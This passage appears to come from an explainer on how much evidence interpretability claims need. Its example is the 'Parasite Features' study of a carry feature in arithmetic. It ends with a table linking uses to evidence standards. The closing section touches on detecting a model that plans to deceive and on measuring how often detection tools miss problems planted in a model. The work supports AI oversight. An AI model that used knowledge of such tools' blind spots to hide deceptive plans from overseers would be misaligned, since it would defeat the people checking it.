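The researchers choose the feature using one set of sums and test it on sums with different numbers. They also fix the number of tests and the pass mark beforehand, for example 90% of 500 swaps.

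Researchers also need controls. Swapping random directions should not change the answers. If an alignment map found the feature, the same search should fail on a copy of the model with random weights. It should also fail to find a false effect, such as a carry worth seven instead of ten. The claim is refuted if the swaps fall below the pass mark on new sums. It is also refuted if removing the feature does no more damage than removing random directions and the researchers find no backup mechanism that takes over.

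Sutter and colleagues ran several of these tests in *Parasite Features*. Swapping their feature changed answers much as a carry should. But removing the two dimensions it came from only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. They could also use the trace of the carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten.

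Finally, they moved the activation to many points in these two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For a faithful feature that tracks singular and plural verbs, by contrast, ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced their verb forms. Together, these results strongly suggest that the carry feature is a parasite, although it would have passed on its swap score alone. Sutter and colleagues note that models can compensate for a missing part, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions.

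Even if a feature passed every test, the tests would not show how the model computes the carry or how later layers use it. The result would apply only to two-digit sums in the wording tested. A slightly different direction might also pass, so the feature's exact direction would remain uncertain.

### How much evidence a use requires

Few uses need the whole protocol. Lee and colleagues argue that debugging requires falsifiable claims, that detecting a faulty mechanism behind plausible answers requires reproducible ones, and that anticipating failures requires predictive ones. Together with the tests above, this suggests roughly the following standards:

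| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | A good score and sensible examples |
| Debugging or steering | The predicted effect in the original model, and a check for side effects |
| Detecting faulty reasoning behind good answers | The same finding across training runs, wordings and datasets, with the main rivals excluded |
| Forecasting failures | Correct predictions about new inputs, stated beforehand |
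| Making a safety decision | All of the above, a search for the worst cases, and success on models with known workings |

Safety decisions need the most evidence because they often depend on not finding something, such as a sign that a model plans to deceive. Testing one feature can't show that nothing else in the model matters. Researchers would also have to intervene on parts outside the explanation, as Gupta and colleagues did, and measure how often their tool misses problems they planted. Even if a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than 1% of similar cases, which could still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.
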